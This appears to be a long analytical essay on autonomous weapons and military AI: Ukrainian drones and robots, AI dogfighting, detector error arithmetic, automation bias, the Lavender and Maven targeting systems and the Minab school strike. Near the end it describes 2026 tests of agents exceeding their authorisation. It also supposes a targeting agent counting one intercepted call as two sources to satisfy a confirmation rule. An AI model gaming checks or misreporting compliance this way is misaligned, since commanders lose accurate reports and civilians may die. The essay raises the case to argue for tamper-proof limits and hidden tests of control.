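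The comparison probably overstates how much the software helps. Very good pilots succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time without it, so guidance might raise their rate by half or double it, not multiply it by five. People may also save guided drones for clear days and large targets. Guided drones usually hit the tank or trench, but not always at a point that destroys it.

In a more controlled test in September 2026, Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology programme, had seven companies' drones fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Companies needed two hits in three attempts to pass, and six did, according to RBC-Ukraine. A drone with a true success rate of 75 per cent would pass 84 per cent of the time, so the result fits the CSIS figure. But a drone that hit only half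 the time would have an even chance of passing, and the trial took place on a test range, with no enemy trying to stop the drones.

These drones are becoming more common. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about half a per cent of the nearly two million it built that year. The defence ministry says AI-guided strikes rose tenfold during 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. Without the January number, the increase does not show what share of all strikes are AI-guided.

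Even long-range drones can depend on people. CSIS reports that the Lyutyi may be responsible for up to 80 per cent of successful Ukrainian attacks on Russian oil refineries, and that it flies parts of its route by itself while a person mostly steers the final approach. People choose its targets, and analysts plan each mission minute by minute in a document of 15 to 20 pages.

### Drones that may choose their own targets

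Russia's V2U, a loitering munition, is the best candidate for an autonomous weapon with learned target recognition in this war. It compares its camera image with stored pictures of the ground, so it does not need satellite navigation. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat" and has kept using it despite civilian casualties. Ukrainian engineers who examined intercepted V2Us found a powerful onboard computer but no parts that would let an operator control the drone. Observers also reported V2Us choosing targets on their own and flying in groups that coordinate through painted markings.

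Other accounts conflict with this. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia's AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* reports that an operator can take manual control through a Ukrainian mobile-phone SIM card. The two accounts may describe different versions, and a drone with a SIM card can still attack autonomously when nobody is using the link. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) adds the caution "if these reports are true", because the information came from Ukrainian military intelligence. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that both sides' drones still generally needed an operator to identify a target.

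A Ukrainian officer has similarly claimed that the MS001, a Russian version of the Iranian Shahed drone, identifies targets and picks the most important ones, according to TechSpot. The wreck of one contained a radio modem, so that drone may also have had contact with an operator.

A Ukrainian National Guard programmer who uses the name Jack told Euromaidan Press that existing drones have only "task-level autonomy", such as tracking and terminal guidance (*Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*). But an expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes a drone that an operator guides to an area, where it searches for and identifies a target alone if the link fails. By the definition most states use, that drone becomes an autonomous weapon when it starts searching. The expert would not send one 200 kilometres by itself, because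 a fault on the way could make it a danger to civilians or his own side.

No reliable hit rate for the V2U is public. Evidence is therefore scarcest for the weapons that would best test whether machines fight better without people.

### Robots on the ground

Ukraine's ground robots have a longer public record, but most carry supplies. Brave1 counted 2,931 missions in November 2025 and 7,495 in January 2026 (Kabachynskyi, *Ukraine’s Robot Army Is Now Running 7,000 Missions a Month*, 2026). Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counted 7,511 in January and 19,969 in July (*UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions*, 2026). The robots bring ammunition, food and water to the front and take back the wounded and the dead.

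A co-founder of Tencore, which has delivered more than 4,000 ground robots to the Ukrainian army, said in July that only "a very small number" had combat roles (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in "small numbers" in combat roles*). One robot with a machine gun reportedly held a position for about 45 days (Lowy Institute, *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*). Gordon Johnson recommended machines for this kind of job two decades ago, since few soldiers could stay alert in one place for so long. The evidence would be stronger if the army had published how often the enemy attacked the robot and how often somebody had to recharge and reload it.

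In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, without any infantry. Dozens of ground robots and small drones cleared mines, fired machine guns and struck the defenders, and the surviving robots drove back. CSIS calls the attack the first fully unmanned operation, but people steered all the machines remotely.

The first reported surrender to ground robots came in July 2025, when Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade attacked a Russian position in the Kharkiv region with explosive drones and with ground robots carrying anti-tank mines. According to the brigade's account in Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First*, another robot was approaching the wrecked dugout when the Russians inside wrote on cardboard that they wanted to surrender. The Ukrainians saw the sign through a drone's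 camera, and a drone led the two survivors to Ukrainian lines. Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots* reports that infantry had previously been unable to reach the position and entered it only after the surrender.

The two Russians may have survived because the robots were remotely operated, so a person could read the cardboard sign and stop the attack. An autonomous robot with a target profile for dugouts would have needed other software to find the sign, read it and connect it with the people inside. Fear also put the defenders at a disadvantage. They surrendered because they did not want to die, while the attackers could keep sending machines without losing anyone.

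President Volodymyr Zelensky later claimed that unmanned platforms alone had taken an enemy position for the first time in the war and that its occupants had surrendered, but he did not say where. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians Are Surrendering to Robots* suggests he meant an attack north of Kharkiv by the Khartiia brigade, which used 50 aerial drones as well as ground robots. Russian drones dived at the robots, so the operators still had to deal with losses, although none of the operators was in the field.

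### AI pilots

Software has also fought human pilots in simulators and test flights. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams' programs flew simulated F-16 fighters against one another. The winning program, from a small company, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five of their simulated fights. However, the program was given its opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft would have to work out from its sensors, and the fights allowed only guns.

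Heron's program often flew straight at its opponent and fired as they closed. American pilots avoid such attacks in training because the aircraft might collide. The human pilot was in a simulator and could not die either, so the contest did not show that fearlessness is an advantage. The program won because it aimed precisely, reacted quickly and lacked the habits that pilots learn to avoid fatal collisions. An air force that wanted to avoid losing aircraft this way would have to program some of those habits into the software.

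DARPA's software first flew a real aircraft, a modified F-16 called the X-62A, in December 2022. In September 2023 it flew the X-62A in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16, and the two aircraft came within about 600 metres of each other. The software had to obey training rules, and safety pilots on board could take over but did not need to. DARPA did not publish who won.

In 2025 software from the German company Helsing flew a Swedish Gripen E fighter in exercises against another Gripen beyond visual range, and signalled to the pilot on board when to fire. Two uncrewed fighters built for the US Air Force, one by General Atomics and one by Anduril, first flew in August and October that year. The Air Force wants them to accompany crewed fighters, with a person authorising their attacks. All these aircraft are partly autonomous. The tests show that software can manoeuvre a fighter well,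 but not how it would perform against an enemy trying to deceive its sensors.

### Foundation's humanoid robots

Foundation, the company whose co-founder Mike LeBlanc sees a moral duty to send robots into war, shipped two of its Phantom MK-1 robots to Ukraine in February 2026. Reports disagree about what the robots did there, though none claims that they fought. Infostart (2026), relaying TIME's article, mentions mainly reconnaissance, while CNBC described cargo work, according to Zambian Observer's *Ukraine begins testing humanoid combat robots from the US*.

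The MK-1 was about 1.75 metres tall, weighed around 80 kilograms and could carry only 20. It wasn't waterproof and its battery ran down quickly. The trials also showed that a robot at the front needs stronger joints and must be able to get up by itself after a fall, according to InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026). In November Foundation presented a new model, the MK2, which it says keeps out rain and dust and can carry 91 kilograms. Initial production is due to begin in early 2027, but the company ran short of cash in late October and paid its employees late.

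Ukraine's government announced a grant competition for two-legged robots in July through Brave1, which wants them to begin with simple jobs in dangerous places, as Industriemagazin's *Ukraine* (2026) reports. Fedorov, now a private businessman, set a more ambitious goal in September. He wants a humanoid robot to strike a Russian soldier within six months, according to YAC News. He would start humanoids on reloading machine guns, changing batteries and installing sensors.

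These jobs need reliable hands, which Foundation itself considers one of the hardest problems. Legs are another weakness, because mud, trenches and rubble make it hard for a robot to balance. A humanoid also has more parts that can fail than a wheeled robot. If each of its roughly 20 motors has a 1 per cent chance of failing during a mission, the chance that at least one fails is 18 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰). For a robot with four wheel motors, it is 4 per cent.

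*Could humanoid robots replace soldiers on the battlefield?* (Parakilas, 2026) argues that wheeled and tracked robots are simpler and cheaper than humanoids and present a smaller target. They can also work for hours. One Ukrainian unit's Termit robot spent 88.5 hours on the move over 18 trips in a month, or almost five hours a trip, according to the Lowy Institute. Humanoids make most sense indoors. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told CNBC that a human shape suits stairwells, ladders and basements. LeBlanc says humanoids could enter bunkers that drones cannot reach, and that the heat they give off might make the enemy mistake them for soldiers, according to Digi24's *Ucraina testează un robot care să fie trimis pe front*.

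Foundation says a person will keep the final decision on using force, but its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, told CNBC that its robots will need to make fully autonomous decisions when time is short. The company expects that humanoids may carry weapons by 2027, according to Euronews' *When could humanoid robots go to war?* (2026).

### How a good detector can be wrong half the time

An autonomous weapon must recognise targets as well as reach them, and the share of flagged vehicles that are not targets depends on the mix of vehicles in the area. Suppose a tank-hunting drone searches an area with 1,000 vehicles, 20 of them military. Its detector finds 19 of the military vehicles (95 per cent) and wrongly flags about 20 of the 980 civilian ones (2 per cent). Slightly more than half of the vehicles it flags are therefore civilian.

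The general formula for the share of flagged vehicles that are military is

(*m* × *d*) ÷ (*m* × *d* + (1 − *m*) × *f*),

where *m* is the share of all vehicles that are military, *d* is the share of those that the detector finds, and *f* is the share of civilian vehicles it wrongly flags. Here that gives 0.019 ÷ (0.019 + 0.0196), or 49 per cent. If 200 of the 1,000 vehicles were military, the same detector would flag 190 of them and 16 civilian ones, so 92 per cent of its targets would be military. A commander could reasonably use it against an armoured column but not on a busy road behind the front.

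The developers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 2 per cent to about 0.1 per cent to bring the civilian share in the first area down to one in 20. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below 0.1 per cent, they would need to test the detector on about 3,000 civilian vehicles without a false alarm. The result would hold only for vehicles, weather and camera angles like those in the test.

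Checking a second picture prevents fewer mistakes than it might seem to, because the same error can recur. A tractor pulling a long pipe, for example, may resemble a gun in every picture. If the errors in the two pictures were unrelated, only 0.02 × 0.02 of the civilian vehicles would be misclassified both times, or fewer than one in the whole area. Even a correct classification may not show whether a vehicle is a military target. ZIR, a Ukrainian kit that locks on to targets from a kilometre away, can recognise civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks, according to CSIS. Soldiers also drive cars and minivans, so recognising one does not establish who is inside.

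### Decoys, fog and cardboard boxes

An enemy can make these numbers much worse by using decoys. Both armies in Ukraine use inflatable tanks and fake guns. If the enemy adds 30 inflatable tanks to the area and the detector flags 90 per cent of them, that adds 27 false targets. Only 19 of the 66 targets are now real military vehicles, so an army that sends one drone at each target will waste about 70 per cent of its drones or hit civilians with them. The enemy can also camouflage its real vehicles so that the detector misses them.

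CSIS reports that software can recognise some decoys that deceive people, but it also lists decoys among the most pressing problems for target recognition. Both can be true because the enemy changes its decoys as developers retrain their software. For example, a heat camera can often show whether a vehicle's engine has run recently, which exposes a cold inflatable tank, but the enemy can then put a heater inside the decoy.

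Fog, rain, snow and darkness all make ordinary and infrared cameras less reliable. If fog reduces the detection rate from 95 to 60 per cent, a detector finds 12 of 20 military vehicles instead of 19. It may also mistake more civilian vehicles for military ones because the images show less detail. Radar and microphones can help but have their own weaknesses.

People can also deceive a detector by behaving in ways its developers did not expect. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre describes a DARPA test in which engineers spent six days training a detector to recognise marines. Eight marines then tried to approach it unnoticed, and all of them succeeded. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. A human sentry would probably have been suspicious of a moving box, but the detector had learned to recognise people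 walking and missed marines who looked different.

A trick that deceives one drone can deceive every drone with the same software until its developers retrain it, whereas human sentries may not all be deceived by the same trick. Lacking fear does not protect a machine from being deceived, and a frightened soldier might even do better because he is looking for reasons to be suspicious.

### What explains the successes

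Price, numbers, precision and distance explain most of the successes at least as well as the absence of fear does.

| Case | Who chose the targets | Likeliest reasons for success |
|---|---|---|
| Manually flown drones in Ukraine | Pilots | Low price, large numbers, distance from the enemy |
| Drones with terminal guidance | Pilots | Resistance to jamming, no signal delay, less need for skill |
| Surrender to ground robots, July 2025 | Operators | Expendable robots, the defenders' fear |
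| Supply robots | Not applicable | Distance, expendable robots |
| AlphaDogfight program | Software | Aim, reaction speed, exact information, readiness to risk a collision |
| V2U | Probably software | Success rate unknown |

Manually flown drones have changed the war even though at least four out of five miss. An army that can make nine attempts at a tank does not depend on fearlessness to destroy it. Drone pilots also feel fear, and the enemy hunts them, but they are usually kilometres away from the soldiers they attack. If they rode in the drones, fear would matter a great deal, but the army would also be short of pilots after a week.

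Terminal guidance may help more by reducing the skill pilots need than by removing the effects of fear. Manual flying takes long practice, while soldiers can learn to use a drone with autonomous features in half an hour to a day, according to CSIS. An army can therefore give its less experienced pilots much of the accuracy of its best ones, whether or not fear affects their flying.

Supporters of the fearlessness argument can fairly point out that few soldiers would carry an armed anti-tank mine up to a dugout, and that an officer who ordered them to might face a mutiny. But an army can send a remotely operated robot to do it just as easily as an autonomous one.

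The machine gun that stayed in position for 45 days is better evidence for Johnson's argument, because the job requires endurance and indifference to near misses. But it is only one robot, and its record does not show that it would have fought better if software had chosen its targets. Brigadier General Andriy Biletskyi, who commands Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps, expects units that make full use of ground robots to need up to 30 per cent fewer infantry by the end of 2026, which means they would still need most of their infantry.

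### Field data that would separate the causes

Ukraine may already have some of the necessary data, since its defence ministry records every ground-robot mission in a combat system called Delta. Published totals of missions or hits cannot be used to isolate the effect of guidance, because guided drones may also have better pilots or easier targets. An army could measure that effect by fitting every drone in a batch with a guidance module and switching it on for a randomly chosen half of the flights. It would record the jamming, weather, target type and result of each flight, including failures.

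A module that raised the hit rate from 40 to 75 per cent would show a clear effect after about 30 flights in each group. Comparing flights with and without jamming would show how much of the improvement came from the module continuing to work after the link was lost.

To measure how fear affects aim, the army would also need to record where each pilot was and whether the enemy was shelling the position. If pilots in safe bunkers far from the front hit no more often than equally skilled pilots under fire, fear has little effect on their aim. Detecting a difference between hit rates of, say, 40 and 35 per cent would take about 1,500 flights in each group, a small number for an army that uses hundreds of thousands of drones. But commanders could not randomly assign pilots to come under fire, and the pilots nearest the front may differ from the others in other ways.

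The army could usefully compare ground robots with crewed vehicles that make the same deliveries on the same routes. It would need to know how many of each arrived, how many it lost, and how many crews turned back after near misses although their vehicles still worked. Only the last number measures fear directly, and even some of those crews would have been right to turn back. For armed robots, the army could compare how soon remotely operated guns and guns that soldiers operate from the trench start firing again after a near miss.

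Autonomous choice of targets would need a separate test. An army would have to record everything a weapon flagged and everything it hit, then have people identify those objects without knowing how the software had classified them. It would also have to count the military vehicles that the weapon flew past. An army that published only its hits would leave out the 20 civilian vehicles in the example above.

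## Whether people keep control when machines choose targets

An army can lose control of a targeting system in three ways. Its operators may be unable to intervene in time, its commanders may be unable to predict what the system will strike, or the system may act outside its instructions. Each can happen even when a person is formally in charge and has a button to press.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. This requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, so a commander with a reliable stop button can still lose control if her information is ten years old. They add that people can keep control at one level and lose it at another. For example, if a missile crew hits the building they aimed at, but it is a school and not the barracks they meant to hit, they controlled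 the missile but not the attack.

### Too little time to intervene

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but the crew told their captain that it was a descending F-14 fighter. He had less than four minutes between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The Navy's investigators concluded that the crew expected an attack and unconsciously made the data fit that expectation.

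The system's design made this mistake easier. Its large displays did not show altitude, so sailors had to work out whether an aircraft was climbing or descending from numbers on a small screen. According to a later analysis, the computer had also given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for another aircraft, which was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received information about that aircraft instead of the airliner.

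Trusting the computer would probably have saved the airliner, but in March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, trusting one led an American crew to shoot down a British Tornado, killing the two airmen aboard. The crew operated a Patriot battery, which defends an area against missiles and aircraft, and the system had classified the Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because its equipment had failed. A British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and that their training had not concentrated on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course, but they had good reason not to wait because they thought the missile was coming for them.

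Ten days later another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the battery's superiors ordered it to make its launchers ready but not to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, which the superiors had not predicted.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in the first month of the war. With that many friendly aircraft in view of many radars, even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen eventually, but any one crew would see too few to learn from experience to expect them.

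### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. It can lead people to follow a bad recommendation or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges during a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that usually alerted them when a gauge needed attention. These students missed 41 per cent of the events that the aid failed to flag, while students without the aid missed 3 per cent. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

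People also defer to machines when deciding whether to kill. Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked volunteers to decide whether images showed enemies or civilians, and whether to launch a simulated strike. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, most people changed their answers, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50. Nobody was in danger in the experiment. Soldiers might check more carefully because the consequences are real, or less carefully because they are tired and have many more targets to review.

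Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticisms of one kind of military AI do not always apply to another. Automation bias, for example, is a problem when someone reviews a machine's proposals or supervises its actions. When a weapon attacks without human supervision, automation bias does not arise during the attack, and control depends on whether the commander could predict the result before launch.

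### Lavender

The best-known allegation that people merely approved a machine's choices concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli army used in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers in +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call. Fortune (2024), which had not verified the claims, reported that Lavender scored people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, listed as many as 37,000 people and was right about 90 per cent of the time.

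In a report quoted by Longreads (2024), one officer said that people normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, to make sure that the person was male. Another officer, quoted in The Guardian's *'The Machine Did It Coldly'*, said he had "zero added-value as a human" except as a stamp of approval.

If those figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on the list. Checking that a target is male would hardly help them. Suppose 200 of the 3,700 were women. The check would remove those 200 and leave 3,500 men whom the software had wrongly identified as militants. The error rate may also understate the problem, because it depends on who counts as a militant. Abraham's sources said that police officers and civil-defence workers could resemble militants in the data. (The figures do not show how many of the people listed the army attacked.)

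The Israeli army (IDF, 2024) says the claim that Lavender selects targets is completely false. In a statement last updated in October 2026, it describes Lavender as a database that organises existing intelligence. The IDF's rules require an analyst to identify each target independently, an intelligence officer to approve it and a commander to decide on the strike. The IDF had earlier told the Guardian that Lavender is "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". But in November 2023 it acknowledged using automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", according to the AI Incident Database.

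Both accounts could be partly true, since the army mostly describes its rules and the officers describe what they did. For example, an analyst could carry out the required examination in 20 seconds. The army could answer much of the allegation by releasing records of how long each review took and how many targets analysts rejected. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but adds that nobody can fully check the reports without access to the systems.

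Habsora, or "the Gospel", is a related Israeli tool that suggests buildings and other objects for analysts to examine. After the tool was first used in 2021, an American group found that its training data included plenty of targets but lacked things that analysts had decided were not targets, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). This gap is serious because software trained only on buildings that analysts approved cannot easily learn that a particular kind of warehouse only looks military. The army may have corrected this since.

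### Targeting in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces planned their strikes with the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar signals and intercepted messages into a single picture of the battlefield. It can also match targets with the units best placed to strike them and suggest which munitions to use, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Claude ran inside Maven, although the Pentagon was then trying to remove it from its systems. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* reports that the combined system suggested and ranked hundreds of targets.

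*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, an average of over 400 a day. Maven supported almost all of the American strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). AI made the targeting faster but did not make the campaign decisive. By July the American commander in the region, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington that he had nearly run out of targets, yet the war was still going on in late November.

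The worst known mistake came on the first day, when two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children (Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, 2026). *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports at least 168 deaths. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The Pentagon has not released its own investigation, so most details come from officials who described it anonymously.

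The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main American targeting database still listed the site as military. By 2017, walls and separate entrances had divided the school from the base, and a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and play markings, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. American analysts noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the targeting database.

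*How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, reports that intelligence staff, imagery specialists, target planners, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the target, and that confidence it was military stayed high throughout. If five reviewers worked independently and each had an even chance of noticing a mistake, they would all miss it only about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵). But adding reviewers would hardly reduce the risk if they all relied on the same wrong record.

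A civilian-harm team might have asked whether the school was really a military target. Michigan Public (2026) explains that these teams check that targets are military and help to list schools and religious sites that forces must not strike. Hegseth had cut them by 90 per cent. The team at Central Command, which ran the war, had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the school. Crow and Warren (2026), two members of Congress, cite a finding by the Pentagon's inspector general that the department no longer has the "personnel and capabilities" it needs to meet its legal duties to protect civilians.

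### What the software contributed

No one has shown that the software chose to bomb a school. Planners reportedly used Maven to do in minutes what had once taken staff hours, and some expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Palantir says that finding such errors is not its responsibility and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If the planners expected a warning, they made the same mistake as the students who ignored their gauges because the computer aid gave no warning.

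In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) blames the people who compiled the target list over many years, and argues that AI could have prevented the attack by comparing satellite images or searching the internet. He is probably right that the false record did not come from AI. People made the same kind of mistake without AI in 1999, when NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, partly because its targeting databases did not show that the embassy had moved. Maven's most likely contribution to the Minab attack was indirect, because it let commanders prepare more than 1,000 targets faster than people could question the records behind them.

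After the strike, Palantir added a function that searches the intelligence behind a target for reasons to reject it. It has reportedly found some anomalies already. This is a sensible use of the technology, but planners could come to rely on it too, and assume that a target without a warning is military.

### How long careful review would take

One person can review 1,000 targets in under six hours at 20 seconds each. At ten minutes each, the review takes about 167 hours.

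| Time per target | Hours for 1,000 targets | Eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 167 | 21 |
| 1 hour | 1,000 | 125 |

An army that wants to strike 1,000 targets in a day needs 21 reviewers, each working one eight-hour shift, to spend ten minutes on every target. That isn't many people for a force that fires missiles costing around $2 million each. A Georgetown University study of an American corps that used Maven found about 20 people doing targeting work that had taken roughly 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An army that saves that much labour can use some of it to check targets. When reviewers approve planned targets in seconds, it is usually because commanders have chosen to work that way.

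A ten-minute review would be too long for a rocket launcher that will drive away in five, and extra staff could not have given the Patriot crew more than its one minute. Time pressure is a strong argument for automatic missile defence, but it does little to justify rushing the review of a building that has stood in the same place for ten years.

Even ten minutes of review helps only if the reviewer has independent evidence to check. A reviewer who spent an hour rereading the Minab record would have become more confident that the school was a military site, but would probably have found the school after five minutes with a recent satellite image and a search engine.

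### Whether training and design help

Telling people about automation bias only partly prevents it. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that such training made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but no less likely to miss events the automated aid failed to mention. Teams of two made as many of these errors as individuals. Both results are discouraging given Minab, where the problem was a missing warning and several people checked the target.

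Letting people see the machine fail seems more useful than warning them that it might. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the aid make mistakes in training checked its later advice more thoroughly. Some people still followed a wrong diagnosis, and the experiment was small.

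General knowledge of AI may help too, though people who know a little may judge its advice worse than people who know nothing. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, while those who knew slightly more relied on it too much, a bias that levelled off among people with more knowledge. An army that gives officers a half-day introduction to a new targeting tool could move them from distrust to overconfidence.

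Designers can also change what reviewers see and when they see it. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave 30 pilots in a flight simulator an aid for dealing with ice. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence at each moment stalled less often than those who knew only its overall reliability. But a confidence display works only if the confidence is justified, and everyone's confidence was high at Minab.

The most promising change is to make people form their own opinion first. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested interfaces that made people decide before seeing an AI's advice, wait for the advice or ask for it. People using these interfaces followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice and an explanation immediately, but they liked the interfaces less. The task was choosing healthier ingredients for meals, so the effect might differ in a targeting cell. An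 army could easily try the method by having an imagery specialist describe a building from a recent picture before seeing its label in the database. Commanders who want many targets quickly would probably dislike the extra step more than the volunteers did.

### Systems that act outside their instructions

In several tests during 2026, AI agents went beyond what their developers had authorised. An agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that works through a task in many steps and decides how to do it. Whether these results apply to weapons depends on how much of the attack an agent runs.

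They hardly apply to the small classifier in a tank-hunting drone. If the drone hits a tractor, its software has done what its designers programmed it to do, but with a result they did not want. The software makes no plans, so it cannot look for a way around the limits of its search area.

The results are more relevant to agents that plan attacks, as the Pentagon's Agent Network project intends them to. Suppose an agent must get as many rocket launchers as possible onto tonight's strike list, and each one needs confirmation from two intelligence sources. If the agent has only one source for a launcher, it might count two reports of the same intercepted call as separate sources, and the officer who sees the finished list would find two sources beside every target. The agent would not need a hostile purpose to do this, since breaking the spirit of the rule would help it complete the task.

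Engineers can prevent an agent from changing some of its limits. A separate program that the agent cannot alter, like Arkin's ethical governor, could enforce limits on the search area, time and number of shots, and a person could physically control the launch circuit. But a rule such as "attack only fighters" would require the program to recognise civilians, which is also a problem for Arkin's governor.

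There seems to be no public case of a fielded weapon working around its limits like this. That is weak reassurance, because few fielded weapons contain such agents and armies publish little about their failures. For now, automation bias and outdated information are much better documented dangers.

### The record of human control

Supporters of automation can fairly answer that humans also kill the wrong people when no machine recommends it. In October 2015, the crew of an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. They were looking for a different building, but their targeting system first pointed to an empty field, so they chose the hospital, a large building nearby that seemed to fit the description. When the aircraft changed position, the system pointed to the right building, but the crew kept the hospital as their target.

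More time does not always prevent mistakes either. In August 2021 American drone operators followed an aid worker's car around Kabul for about eight hours before a missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The operators believed he was carrying a bomb and interpreted his ordinary errands as preparations for an attack. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such mistakes "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He thinks AI that merely copies existing methods can make the same mistakes faster.

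These cases show that a person's approval is not enough to prevent mistakes, but they do not show that software does better. According to 2024 Pentagon data reported by the Air Force Times, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather and poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent. The software has probably improved since, but recognising an object is only part of choosing a target. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven correctly detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander ordered an attack, which killed two men and tore an arm off a third. The survivor says they were farm workers on their way home, though the American military rejected his claim.

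Shabibi also finds no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where reported harm rose after American forces began using the software in December 2017. But the increase cannot be attributed to Maven, because the military keeps secret which strikes used it and the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes there earlier that year.

### A test of whether control is real

An army could test its reviewers by planting false targets among the real ones, as airports test baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to their screens. The reviewers would work at wartime speed without knowing which targets were false, and a separate team would remove any false targets they approved before anyone could fire. If the army planted 29 false targets and the reviewers caught them all, it could be 95 per cent confident that they catch more than nine in ten false targets of that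 kind. Some of the planted targets should resemble Minab, with a database entry that is wrong but gives no sign of doubt, and a recent photograph, stored elsewhere, that shows why it is wrong.

The share of targets that reviewers reject is also informative if someone has separately measured how often the software is wrong. Without that measurement, a low rejection rate could just mean that the software makes few mistakes. But if 10 per cent of its recommendations are known to be mistaken and reviewers reject 1 per cent, they are catching at most a tenth of the mistakes.

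Before each exercise, testers could ask commanders to mark which objects in an area an autonomous weapon will attack. If the commanders often guess wrong, they cannot predict the weapon well enough to control it. To find out whether supervisors can intervene in time, testers could signal at random moments that an attack must stop and count how often the supervisor stops it before impact. They should repeat this with one supervisor watching 20 weapons and with the radio link jammed. Agents that plan attacks need a harder test, in which breaking a rule would help them complete the mission and they have no sign that anyone is checking.

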